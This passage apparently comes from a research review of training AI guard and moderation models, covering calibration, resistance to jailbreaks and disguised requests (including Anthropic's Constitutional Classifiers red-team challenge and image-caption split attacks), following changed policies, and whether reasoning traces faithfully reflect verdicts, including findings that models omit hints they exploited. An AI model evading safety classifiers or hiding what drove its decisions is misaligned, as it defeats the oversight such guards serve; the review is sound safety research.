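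A guard developer could adopt these rewards easily, because with two verdicts a stated confidence of 0.9 in "safe" means a probability of 0.1 for "unsafe". But the experiments used mathematics and general questions, and they measured calibration and overall ranking, not recall at 1% false positives. Stated confidence is weak at such a strict threshold. When Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence, it caught 15.5% of harmful items at 1% false positives with reasoning and 10.0% without. When they used the same prompts but took scores from the label probabilities, it caught 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. On several test sets, it caught no harmful items using stated confidence.

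This is probably because models output only a few round numbers. A model's highest score might be 95, and it might give that score to 2% of harmless messages. An operator can then flag either all of those messages or none of them, so no threshold gives a false positive rate of 1%, however well calibrated the scores are.

### Scoring the label directly

Antunes and colleagues point out that a Brier reward makes reinforcement learning unnecessary for a model that outputs only a verdict. Suppose the model samples option a with probability pₐ and receives the reward cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 for the right option and 0 for any other. The average policy gradient is

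Σₐ pₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇log pₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σₐ (pₐ − cₐ)².

The first step uses the fact that p times the gradient of log p equals the gradient of p. The right-hand side is half the negative gradient of the Brier score, summed over the options, so reinforcement learning with this reward trains on the Brier score using noisy gradient estimates. For example, if the label is "unsafe" and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, sampling "unsafe" gives a reward of 0.4 and sampling "safe" gives −0.4. Only the average over many samples gives the right gradient. When the label is known, the gradient can be computed without sampling.

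Antunes and colleagues train their model on log loss and the Brier score together, then choose a temperature on held-out data. On synthetic documents, the temperature lowered the ECE of multiple-choice decisions from 0.188 to 0.033 but raised the ECE of yes-or-no decisions from 0.012 to 0.030. It also made the probabilities worse on public datasets, which is another reason for operators to recalibrate on their own traffic. A first version trained on real legal documents sorted them into 28 types with an ECE of 0.011. Another language model labeled those documents, so this figure measures calibration against that model's labels.

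This adds to the case for direct training of guard models that don't reason. The direct scores in Chegini and colleagues' experiment were also better at a strict threshold.

A reasoning moderator has to sample its trace, but the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" are then available without further sampling. A developer could therefore train the verdict with a proper scoring rule and use reinforcement learning only for the trace. DCPO splits training similarly, but it trains a confidence number that the model states. Label probabilities would also avoid the round numbers that make stated confidence coarse at a 1% false positive rate.

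## Resistance to adversarial prompts and unfamiliar policies

Some users try to get past a guard model, and operators keep changing the rules it has to apply. Zheng and colleagues expect a model that reasons about a policy to handle both problems better than one that learned to reproduce labels. Researchers have tested this in three ways.

An adversarial prompt disguises a request that the guard model has learned to flag, perhaps as fiction or a hypothetical question. A new-category test uses plain requests for a kind of harm missing from the training data, such as copyright infringement for a model that learned about violence and drugs. A policy test supplies the rules only at the time of use. In the hardest version, researchers change a rule so that the correct verdict on the same content flips. A guard model can pass one test and fail another, because recognizing a disguised request requires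 working out what the user wants, while following a new policy can mean allowing content the model has learned to flag.

### RSafe on WildGuardTest

WildGuardTest covers the first two kinds of test. It contains both ordinary and adversarial prompts, and RSafe did not train on it. Zheng and colleagues ran RSafe once with its own eighteen categories and once with WildGuardTest's categories in the instructions. The F1 scores were:

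| Guard model | Adversarial prompts | Ordinary prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.069 | 0.163 | 0.120 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.314 | 0.595 | 0.482 |
| Llama Guard (8B) | 0.609 | 0.872 | 0.772 |
| RSafe | 0.668 | 0.845 | 0.772 |
| RSafe, given the test's categories | 0.717 | 0.899 | 0.823 |

Using its own categories, RSafe beat Llama Guard on adversarial prompts, lost to it on ordinary ones and tied overall. By the formula used earlier for XSTest, the published accuracies imply that RSafe caught about 222 harmful prompts in every 1,000 adversarial ones, compared with 202 for Llama Guard, and raised about 17 fewer false alarms. When given the test's categories, RSafe caught about 265 but raised about 30 more false alarms than before, so part of that improvement came from flagging more prompts.

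These results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because RSafe and Llama Guard also differ in base model, training data and age. Zheng and colleagues deliberately chose comparison models that were released before WildGuardTest and used different category lists. This suits a test of new categories, but it means RSafe was compared with older models.

Much of RSafe's lead may come from its base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rather than from reinforcement learning. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) gave several models a short list of rules with each WildGuardTest example. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model with no guard training, scored an F1 of 78.9, ten points above Llama Guard 3 and 21 above ShieldGemma-9B. The list always included the broken rule when there was one, which made the task easier, and Li and colleagues scored prompts and replies together, so their figures don't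 compare directly with RSafe's. Still, a recent model can beat older guards without guard training. Zheng and colleagues tested a version of RSafe without reinforcement learning on six other test sets but report no WildGuardTest score for it.

### The same guard model before and after reinforcement learning

Few tests of this kind exist for adversarial prompts, and none seems to hold everything else fixed. The gains reported for GuardReasoner and GuardReasoner-Omni are averages over whole test sets, which mix disguised and plain prompts. In addition, GuardReasoner's second training stage used preference pairs rather than GRPO.

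The closest evidence comes from *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at Ant Group trained a guard model for text and images. They ran SFT on about three million examples and then DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The model can answer directly ("fast" mode) or check the policy rule by rule first ("slow" mode). On eight multimodal test sets, three of them built around jailbreaks, F1 rose from 88.7 after SFT to 91.0 after reinforcement learning in slow mode. It rose by half a point on text prompts and fell slightly on text replies. The paper doesn't give separate before-and-after figures for the jailbreak sets, so the multimodal gain could have come from the other five.

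They also built a set of attacks, many of which split a harmful request between an image and a caption so that each looks harmless alone. They ran several guards on it, including SafeGuard-VL-RL, which Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, trained with reinforcement learning alone:

| Guard model | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no guard training | 26.9% | 94.0% |
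| GuardReasoner-VL-7B, SFT then RL | 37.1% | 80.0% |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL, RL only | 42.8% | 89.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 68.0% | 91.3% |
| SingGuard-4B | 67.3% | 84.5% |
| SingGuard-8B | 91.7% | 89.3% |

Reinforcement learning alone did not prepare models for these disguises. GuardReasoner-VL and SafeGuard-VL-RL each caught fewer than half of the attacks, far fewer than Llama Guard 4, which classifies without reasoning. SingGuard's training data included attacks made in the same way, which probably explains most of the 8B model's lead. But the 4B model did no better than Llama Guard 4, so training on this type of attack did not guarantee that a model would detect it well either.

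### Supervised classifiers under sustained attack

Fixed test sets are also limited because their attacks don't adapt to the defence. Anthropic ran a tougher test on classifiers trained entirely by supervised learning. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version of these classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. One classifier screened what users typed, and another scored the assistant's reply as it appeared, so the system could stop a reply partway through.

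Anthropic then paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak in an early version, meaning a single approach that would get detailed answers to most of a list of forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours and found none. The early version refused too many harmless requests, so the team trained another, which raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, the new version cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants still got past all eight levels, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak.

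The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it. A classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The system also uses signals from inside the assistant's network. In 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic.

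This is the best published evidence that any guard system can resist determined attackers, and supervised training of the classifiers was enough to achieve it. But the result is for the whole system, in which an attacker had to get past the assistant's own refusals and the screening of both prompt and reply, with thresholds that Anthropic had tuned. The training data also included many disguised requests in the narrow field the classifiers protect, mainly chemical and biological weapons. Neither project tested a classifier trained with reinforcement learning in the same role, so we can't tell from the results whether one would have done better or worse. The results also don't show how well a classifier would handle unfamiliar policies, because these classifiers learn the rules during training. An operator who rewrites the constitution has to generate new examples and train again.

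### Training on one policy and testing on another

Piao and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison of SFT and GRPO on unfamiliar policies. They wrote five image policies, ranging from L1, which permits every test image, to L5, which forbids even images of kissing. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a single policy, some with SFT and some with GRPO, and tested each copy on all five. The table gives accuracy for L1, where no image breaks the rules, and F1 for the others. The last column is a simple average of the published scores.

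| Training policy | Method | Score on that policy | Average on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, permits everything | No training | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| | SFT | 100 | 0 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 48.1 |
| L4, conventional | No training | 70.9 | 43.9 |
| | SFT | 73.7 | 44.2 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 75.2 | 43.7 |
| L5, very strict | No training | 70.3 | 44.1 |
| | SFT | 84.4 | 43.5 |
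| | Reinforcement learning | 72.9 | 42.6 |

The L1 results are weak evidence for Piao and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning reduces overfitting. After SFT on L1, the model called every image safe under every policy. But "safe" is always the correct answer under L1, so a model that had maximised its reward through reinforcement learning would have learned the same habit. The reinforcement-trained model improved only from 47.5 to 50.0 on L1, and it kept its performance on the other policies because it had learned so little of this one. If it gave the same wrong verdict in every rollout for an image, GRPO would have had no signal to learn from.

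Under L4 and L5, the two methods did about equally well on the unfamiliar policies, and neither clearly improved on the untrained model. The test has only 62 pairs of images, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Another of their comparisons favours reinforcement learning more. They trained SafeGuard-VL-RL on the same data as QwenGuard, another team's SFT model. QwenGuard scored higher on that dataset's own test, with 84.6 against 71.8. On UnsafeBench, an outside test with nine categories of harmful images, QwenGuard scored 43.6 and SafeGuard-VL-RL scored 62.4, compared with 41.7 for the untrained Qwen. QwenGuard had also lost much of its general ability, averaging 36.0 on four image-understanding tests where the other two models averaged about 57. Piao and colleagues show it answering a multiple-choice question about traffic with a safety report, so at least some of its losses came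 from answering in the wrong format.

Reinforcement learning therefore preserved more of the model's existing abilities, which helped it with new images, but the training did not make the model better at following new rules. On the five-policy test, SafeGuard-VL-RL averaged 45.6, above QwenGuard's 32.8 but below the untrained model's 48.7.

### Removing the rule that was broken

An operator may also delete a rule. If a conversation broke only that rule, the correct verdict changes from unsafe to safe. Li and colleagues tried this on DynaBench, DynaGuard's own test set. They removed the violated rule, left the rest of the policy in place and counted how often the verdict flipped to safe:

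| Model | Verdicts that flipped correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |

DynaGuard learned from 40,000 different policies through SFT and GRPO, yet it followed changed policies less often than a general-purpose model half its size. Li and colleagues conclude that the specialised training had weakened its ability to read a policy. It may have learned to recognise conversations that usually break a rule, and then flagged them whether or not the policy included that rule.

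The comparison has two weaknesses. The untrained Qwen3-4B misses most violations under the full policy, with an F1 of 26.9, so its 64% probably rests on few conversations. Li and colleagues also class DynaGuard as a non-reasoning guard, although Hoover and colleagues trained it to answer with or without reasoning. If Li and colleagues ran it without reasoning, the test provides little evidence about the reasoning traces that GRPO rewarded. Reasoning raised Qwen's flip rate by 18 points and might have helped DynaGuard too.

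Changing the order of the rules also affected the verdicts. On GuardSet-X, another set of policies, reordering lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B lost about three points without reasoning and none with it.

### SingGuard's edited rules

Bai and colleagues' test can separate the effect of the rules from that of the content. It has 2,000 examples in four equal groups. Half contain content that is unsafe under SingGuard's standard policy, and half contain content that is safe under it. Within each half, some examples come with a new rule that forbids the content, and the others come only with rules that don't apply to it. The table shows how often each model flagged the content, calculated from the published accuracies.

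| Content under the standard policy | Does a supplied rule forbid it? | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, fast | SingGuard, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Yes | 52.4% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Unsafe | No | 26.2% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Safe | Yes | 38.0% | 54.2% | 57.0% |
| Safe | No | 5.6% | 10.8% | 8.4% |

A model that followed only the rule text would flag everything in the "yes" rows and nothing in the "no" rows. A model that relied only on habit would flag the first two rows at the same rate, and likewise the last two. SingGuard does both to some extent. In slow mode, a rule forbidding the content raises the flagging rate by about 48 points, and harmful-looking content raises it by about 19 points, each regardless of the other factor.

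For the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, the effect of a rule averages 29 points and the effect of content about 18. Training therefore made the model much more responsive to the rules without reducing the effect of the content. The trained model still flagged 28% of the content that looked harmful but broke no active rule.

Because the four groups are the same size, the effect of a rule can also be worked out from overall accuracy. Accuracy is 50% plus half the effect, so SingGuard's 70.9% after SFT implies an effect of about 42 points. Most of the improvement over Qwen had thus happened before reinforcement learning:

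| Stage | Accuracy | Average effect of a forbidding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.7% | 29 points |
| After SFT | 70.9% | 42 points |
| After reinforcement learning, fast mode | 72.0% | 44 points |
| After reinforcement learning, slow mode | 74.2% | 48 points |

The last step produced 65 more correct verdicts out of 2,000 than SFT, too many to explain by chance alone. But Bai and colleagues don't specify whether the SFT model reasoned before answering. If it answered directly, it should be compared with fast mode. In that comparison, reinforcement learning added only about one point of accuracy, and the rest of the gain came from reasoning. They also weighted the reinforcement learning data towards changed rules, exemptions and borderline cases, so some of the gain may come from the data.

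Model size also matters. Qwen3-32B with reasoning, a general model four times as large, had no guard training but scored 70.9% on this test, the same as SingGuard after SFT.

### Matched examples

SFT can also target flipped verdicts directly. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, trained an image guard on pairs of prompts that show the same image under two policies, one that blocks it and one that allows it. For a nude figure in a medical diagram, for example, a policy for medical education might allow the image and a family policy might block it. Alongside the usual loss on the right answer, they added

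L(pair) = max(0, m − [s(blocking) − s(allowing)]),

where s is the model's score for "unsafe" under each policy and m is the gap the researchers want between them. Suppose m is 1. A model that ignores the policy gives the image the same score twice, so its loss stays at 1 however well it recognises nudity. If the scores are 2.0 under the blocking policy and 0.5 under the allowing one, the gap is 1.5 and the loss is 0. The model can reduce this loss only by responding to the policy.

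Their test has 2,000 combinations of image and policy, built from 265 images. Besides F1, they report a policy shift score, which gives credit only when a model handles a flip on the same image correctly. All the models below come from Qwen's vision-language family:

| Model | Training | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No guard training | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| QwenGuard-7B | SFT | 39.2 | 9.6 |
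| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | RL only | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | Reasoning SFT, then RL | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | SFT, then matched pairs | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL had a respectable F1 but rarely changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. SafeGuard-VL-RL was no better at making these changes than the untrained model, and worse than QwenGuard, which was trained on the same data with SFT. PolicyShiftGuard scored far higher than any of them without reinforcement learning or a reasoning trace, and it took 0.16 seconds to produce a verdict, compared with 3.3 seconds for GuardReasoner-VL.

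PolicyShiftGuard had an advantage because its training examples came from the same process as the test. Song and colleagues checked for this with twelve policies that they kept out of training. The 7B model's policy shift score fell from 73.8 on the policies it was trained on to 70.4 on the new ones. The 3B model's score fell from 79.0 to 50.5, so the smaller model had relied more on the policies it was trained on. Nobody has trained a guard on these pairs with reinforcement learning, which might work as well or better.

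Piao and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed and changed the data. They edited harmful images to remove only the offending detail, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera, and repeated their reinforcement learning with these near-identical pairs. The average over their five policies rose from 45.6 to 49.4. This put the model just above the untrained Qwen, which training on the original images had not done.

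Li and colleagues offer a similar comparison for text. Their guard model, LPG, started from Qwen3-4B, as DynaGuard-4B did, and learned by supervised training from 40,000 examples with freshly drawn and shuffled lists of rules. Instead of writing a trace, it passes its internal state back through the network ten times before answering. Li and colleagues tested it on an altered DynaBench, in which they shuffled the rules in half of the examples and removed the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe ones:

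| Model | Accuracy on altered DynaBench |
|---|---|
| DynaGuard-4B, SFT then RL | 59.5% |
| LPG training data, no reasoning | 68.1% |
| LPG, ten internal steps | 72.2% |
| LPG training data, written reasoning | 73.1% |

Changing the training data appears to matter more here than reasoning, with a gain of nearly nine points compared with four or five. But removing rules also left more safe examples in the test, and a model that called everything safe would score about 66%, so part of the nine-point gain could come from flagging less. An F1 score for the version without reasoning would show whether it did, but Li and colleagues don't give one. DynaGuard-8B, which is twice the size of LPG, came close to it with 71.8%.

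Two guards trained with both methods also show how much the training data matters. Feng and colleagues tested AdaGuard, which also learned from matched pairs, and DynaGuard on both guards' benchmarks, and each did better on the kind of policy its own developers had written. AdaGuard-8B led by 25 points on its own test, and DynaGuard-8B led by three points on DynaBench.

The advantage of one training method over another can almost disappear on unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues compared guards on PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether an AI agent's actions on the web break a given policy. None of the guards had been trained on it. LPG-4B scored an F1 of 77.9, GuardReasoner-8B 77.6 and DynaGuard-4B 77.0. GPT-4o, a much larger general model with no specialised guard training, scored 87.8.

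## Whether explanations match the decisions they accompany

PolicyShiftGuard and LPG can follow a changed policy without writing out their reasoning. Many operators still want the reasoning because a user may appeal a blocked message, and a reviewer then needs to know why the model blocked it. The explanation helps only if it is accurate, and it can be wrong in several ways.

### Four properties of an explanation

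In the earlier ski-lodge prompt, a user asks how to move into an abandoned lodge without anyone noticing. A guard model might output an explanation that the lodge is empty, the user is worried about winter safety and nobody would be hurt. This explanation is plausible, and a busy reviewer might accept it even though the correct label is "unsafe". Researchers measure plausibility by asking people or a strong language model to rate the text, so a high rating shows only that the text is convincing.

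An explanation should agree with the verdict. If the model writes that moving in without permission is trespass and then answers "safe", either the explanation or the verdict must be wrong. To measure agreement, a person or a model judge reads the reasoning trace, decides which verdict it supports, and compares that with the verdict the model gave.

The explanation should also apply the policy correctly. The model might write that a prompt about squatting breaks the rule against violent crime and answer "unsafe". The verdict is right and follows from the explanation, but squatting falls under the rule on non-violent crime. A judge can catch this mistake only by checking the explanation against both the prompt and the policy.

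Finally, the explanation should reflect what caused the verdict. Suppose the model has learned to flag any mention of acting unnoticed, and writes a sound paragraph about trespass whenever the message involves a building. Its explanation of the ski-lodge verdict would pass the other three checks, even though trespass played no part in the decision. A researcher couldn't discover this by reading the trace, and would have to change something, such as deleting "without anyone noticing" but leaving the trespass in, and see whether the verdict changes.

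In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a test of this kind on 12 open-weight reasoning models. He added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning. The share of these cases in which it did ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A version of the test for moderation might add a line claiming that the legal team had already approved the message.

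Even this test depends on what counts as mentioning the hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. By a keyword count, models acknowledged the hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their final answers. An operator who hides the trace and shows users only a short final explanation could therefore leave out a factor that influenced the decision.

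### Meta's results

Liu and colleagues at Meta studied how a moderation model's explanations change during reinforcement learning. They define "faithfulness" as following the instructions in the prompt and "factuality" as keeping to the facts in the policy, which is close to using the policy correctly. Neither term refers to what caused the verdict. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored both, and a smaller model that detects unsupported claims also scored factuality.

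By these measures, reinforcement learning alone made the model worse at following instructions, while running SFT first preserved the format but led to more claims that the policy didn't support.

Factual errors appeared to fall during training in some runs, but Liu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to shorter traces. If each factual claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, a trace with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and a trace with two claims has about a 10% chance. The model would seem four times as reliable even though its claims about the policy were no more accurate.

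The same effect could make two-stage training look worse. If SFT led the model to write longer traces, the model would have more chances to make an unsupported claim, even if each claim was just as reliable. An error rate per claim would account for trace length, but the team doesn't report one.

They also conclude that the model increasingly wrote justifications after the fact to fit the correct label, which goes further than their evidence. The model isn't given the label during reinforcement learning, so it can at most learn to justify the verdict it predicts will be rewarded. A judge that reads only the trace can't distinguish such a justification from a genuine misreading of the policy. The rubric reward that Meta added later grades the reasoning, but the team reports its benefit for accuracy, not for these two error scores.

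### ConsisGuard

In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) examined guard models whose verdicts contradict their reasoning. They call the error under-enforcement when the reasoning describes a harm but the verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement when the reasoning identifies nothing wrong but the verdict is "unsafe".

They have a language model score each output. It scores how well the reasoning applies the policy, and how well the verdict follows from the reasoning, the latter on a scale from 1 to 10. The overall score is a weighted average:

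S = λ · policy + (1 − λ) · agreement.

The average can hide which problem a model has. With equal weights, an output that scores 10 for policy and 2 for agreement averages 6, and so does one with the scores reversed. The researchers therefore count enforcement failures by applying a threshold to the agreement score alone.

ConsisGuard uses only supervised training. DeepSeek-R1 receives the policy, a message from GuardReasoner's training data and the correct label, and writes a rationale. The researchers discard rationales with a low consistency score and run SFT on the rest.

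They then try to tie the reasoning to the verdict inside the network. They locate the attention heads that most affect the writing of the rationale and those that most affect the verdict, and summarise their activity in two vectors, v(R) and v(Y). Further training adds the loss

‖v(R) − v(R)*‖² + ‖v(Y) − v(Y)*‖² + η ‖(v(Y) − v(R)) − (v(Y)* − v(R)*)‖²,

where the starred vectors come from outputs with high consistency scores. The last term preserves the relation between the two vectors. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its SFT version.

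A model trained by ordinary SFT made both kinds of enforcement error. Filtering the rationales made both less common, and the internal alignment reduced them further. These are the average F1 and consistency scores for the 7B models:

| Training | Prompts, F1 | Prompts, consistency | Replies, F1 | Replies, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 8.02 | 68.1 | 8.42 |
| SFT on filtered rationales | 81.1 | 9.11 | 80.8 | 9.09 |
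| SFT and internal alignment | 81.6 | 9.39 | 81.7 | 9.41 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 80.7 | 9.65 | 80.9 | 9.71 |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement in both measures. Alignment adds about 0.3 points of consistency, but this gain is hard to interpret because scores for the same model can vary by more than that. The untrained model scored 8.02 on prompts in one comparison and 8.39 in the separate comparison that included DPO.

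DPO produced the most consistent outputs, though its F1 was slightly lower. Wang and colleagues argue that preference training improves only surface consistency and does less to strengthen the link between rationale and verdict inside the network. But they measure that link with the same kind of vectors that their loss trains the model to match, which gives ConsisGuard an advantage on this measure. A fairer test would alter the rationale and check whether the verdict changed accordingly. They also didn't train a version with GRPO, so their results don't show how reinforcement learning affects enforcement errors.

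The consistency score may still help operators choose which outputs to send to human reviewers, since outputs with lower scores also had lower F1. This would work even if muddled rationales didn't cause the wrong verdicts, because difficult messages could produce both.

### Altering the reasoning

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested whether models' answers follow from their reasoning by altering that reasoning. Each model first answered a question normally. It then answered again, continuing from a misleading passage, written by OpenAI's o3, that had been placed at the start of its reasoning. In a separate run, o3 identified which answer each part of the output supported, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators.

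The test includes only cases where the planted passage supports a different answer from the model's own reasoning. To pass, a model must keep its reasoning and answer consistent in both runs, changing its position only if it points to the reason. The passage must also change either the model's later reasoning or its answer.

In a hypothetical version of this test with the ski-lodge prompt, the model normally writes about trespass and answers "unsafe", but a researcher starts its reasoning with the claim that an abandoned building has no owner, so moving in harms nobody. If the model accepts this claim and answers "safe", it passes, even though the verdict is wrong. If it develops the planted argument but answers "unsafe" without explanation, it fails, because something other than the written reasoning must have produced the verdict.

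The model also fails under the published formula if it objects that abandoned buildings usually do have owners and still answers "unsafe", since neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. A guard developer would want this behaviour. Most failures came from inconsistent outputs rather than a lack of influence, so the problem is limited.

Han and colleagues used 7,186 questions and found about half of the outputs unfaithful across twelve models. They also compared versions of two model families at different stages of training. These are the shares of cases that passed:

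| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| SFT only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | – |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

SFT largely preserved faithfulness, though Olmo's rate fell by 4.5 points. Adding RLVR after SFT lowered the rate by 13.7 points for MiMo and 10.5 for Olmo. The researchers suggest that SFT trains the model to reproduce a coherent trace and answer, while RLVR mainly rewards the format and the final answer, so a model can earn full reward even if it contradicts itself.

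That explanation should also apply to reinforcement learning without SFT, yet the MiMo model trained that way scored almost the same as the base model. The comparison isn't exact, since only 54% of the questions qualified for that model, compared with 69% for the base model and 72% for the two-stage one. Still, the result gives little reason to expect every model trained with RLVR to become less faithful.

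The seven tasks covered programming, mathematics, logic, tables, biomedical texts, legal questions and reviews of scientific papers, but not moderation. Results varied widely between tasks. The two-stage MiMo model passed 7.1% of cases in mathematics and 85.8% in law, while the model trained with reinforcement learning alone passed 33.5% and 77.9%. Legal questions are probably the closest to moderation because they also involve applying rules to a case, and the two-stage model did better on them. The overall drop may therefore overstate the risk for guard models.

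OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the base model for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, passed only 27.5% of cases. The gpt-oss models often abandoned the planted argument immediately without explaining why. In a guard model, this behavior would make the trace less informative but might make the verdict harder to manipulate.

Evidence from the hint tests is mixed too. Young describes earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on final answers made models somewhat more likely to acknowledge hints, until the improvement levelled off. But when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. A guard model that earns reward by spotting a keyword might be equally unlikely to mention the keyword.

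### Explanations learned from another model

SFT does well on RFEval's test, but the resulting explanations may not describe the model's own decisions. A student trained on GPT-4o's traces learns to write what GPT-4o would have written about a message. Because those traces nearly always lead to the label that follows, the student also learns to base its verdict on the trace. Altering the trace should therefore usually change the verdict.

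The test would still not show why the student wrote a trace that ended in "unsafe". The phrase "without anyone noticing" may have triggered the argument about trespass that its teacher would have given. To find out, the researcher has to alter the message as well as the trace.

In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) object to having teacher models write reasoning traces from a known label, because such traces give only one side of the argument. Their guard model, ARBITER, makes the strongest case that a prompt is safe, then the strongest case that it is unsafe, and compares the two. The Llama-3.1-8B model that later becomes the guard writes its own training traces without seeing the label.

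The researchers then run SFT on these traces with the correct verdict attached. They average the loss separately over each part of the output and give the reasoning a tenth of the weight of the final label, so that a long trace can't outweigh the label. With this loss, ARBITER reached an F1 of 87.1 on the Aegis 2.0 test, compared with 77.8 for the same kind of reasoning under ordinary SFT and 83.9 for SFT without reasoning.

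Two annotators checked 200 of ARBITER's outputs. Its comparison of the two cases agreed with its final verdict about 85% of the time and with the correct label about 80% of the time. Based on the error rates on the whole test set, the verdict would be right about 86% of the time on an equal mix of safe and unsafe prompts. The comparison therefore sometimes favored the wrong answer even when the final verdict was correct.

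The training data may explain this. When the Llama model reached the wrong conclusion in a trace, the training example still paired that trace with the correct verdict, so SFT taught ARBITER to contradict its own argument. An additional loss pulls the comparison towards the correct side, but evidently not always far enough. A developer could drop the contradictory examples. Reinforcement learning with a label-matching reward wouldn't remove the problem, because that reward doesn't penalise the contradiction.

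ARBITER also lists the words that made a prompt unsafe. Islam and colleagues tested these lists directly by deleting the listed phrases from prompts that the model had flagged correctly, then running it again on the edited prompts. When the model was trained and tested on the same dataset, the average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to 0.19 on Aegis 2.0 and from 0.99 to 0.56 on WildGuardMix.

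The phrases clearly affected the verdict. But deleting them also tends to make a prompt less harmful, so any competent guard model should become less confident. A stronger test would also delete other phrases of the same length. If confidence fell less when those were deleted, that would show that ARBITER had picked out the words that mattered most to its verdict.

### Rewarding supported steps

Reinforcement learning can also reward individual reasoning steps. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions that require combining facts from several documents. Each question comes with a list of the evidence needed to answer it, and a verifier checks whether each reasoning step relies only on that evidence.

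They then adjust the GRPO advantage of every step. Let V be 1 for a supported step and 0 for an unsupported one. The multiplier is

M = α + (1 − α)V if the advantage is positive,

M = α + (1 − α)(1 − V) if it is zero or negative.

The best results came with α = 0, so that training reinforces only supported steps in successful rollouts and discourages only unsupported steps in failed ones. Suppose a guard model writes that the ski-lodge user wants to avoid paying rent, has threatened the owner, and would be trespassing by moving in, but the threat is invented. In the earlier group with six correct rollouts out of eight, ordinary GRPO would give all three steps +0.58 if the verdict was right. With α = 0, the threat would get 0 instead. If the verdict was wrong, α = 0 would give the threat −1.73 and the other two steps 0.

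FaithRL also lets the model decline to answer. The reward for a right answer equals the model's original rate of wrong answers, the penalty for a wrong answer equals its original rate of right answers, and declining earns 0. A model that starts with 59% right and 16% wrong should answer only when its confidence is at least 79%. In moderation, declining could mean passing the case to a human reviewer.

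FaithRL raised the share of supported steps from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while plain GRPO produced no meaningful improvement. For Qwen2.5-7B, FaithRL also lowered the rate of wrong answers to 7.3%, compared with 14.4% for GRPO, with almost no change in the share of correct answers. It added about 14% to the GPU time. When the researchers used the step multiplier without the new reward for answers, the share of correct answers fell from 82.8% to 77.8%, so the method needs both parts.

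Gui and colleagues call a step faithful when the evidence supports it. In moderation, a faithful step would be one that uses the policy and the message correctly. That wouldn't show that the step caused the verdict, because a model can write a well-supported argument and decide for another reason. The verifier used in training also checks whether the evidence supports the steps, so some increase in the share of faithful steps is to be expected. The share rose less, by 6.5%, on mathematics problems outside the training data.

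Moderation datasets rarely list the evidence for each label. AdaGuard's training data for agents comes closest because it names the broken rules, so a verifier could reject an explanation based on the wrong rule. Naming the broken rules would help less with safe messages, where a good explanation has to show why rules that seem relevant don't apply.

### Explanations written after the verdict

Some newer guard models reason without producing text. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes one called LR-Guard, trained with ARBITER as its teacher. LR-Guard adds 32 special tokens after the prompt: eight for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for comparing the two. It processes all of them in one pass, and training pushes its internal states at those positions towards the states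 ARBITER has when writing the corresponding text.

This makes LR-Guard much faster. It took 0.5 seconds to give its full answer on a single prompt, compared with 9.8 seconds for ARBITER. When both models were trained and tested on the same dataset, LR-Guard's F1 was 0.8 points higher than ARBITER's on Aegis 2.0, 0.2 lower on WildGuardMix and 1.4 higher on ToxicChat.

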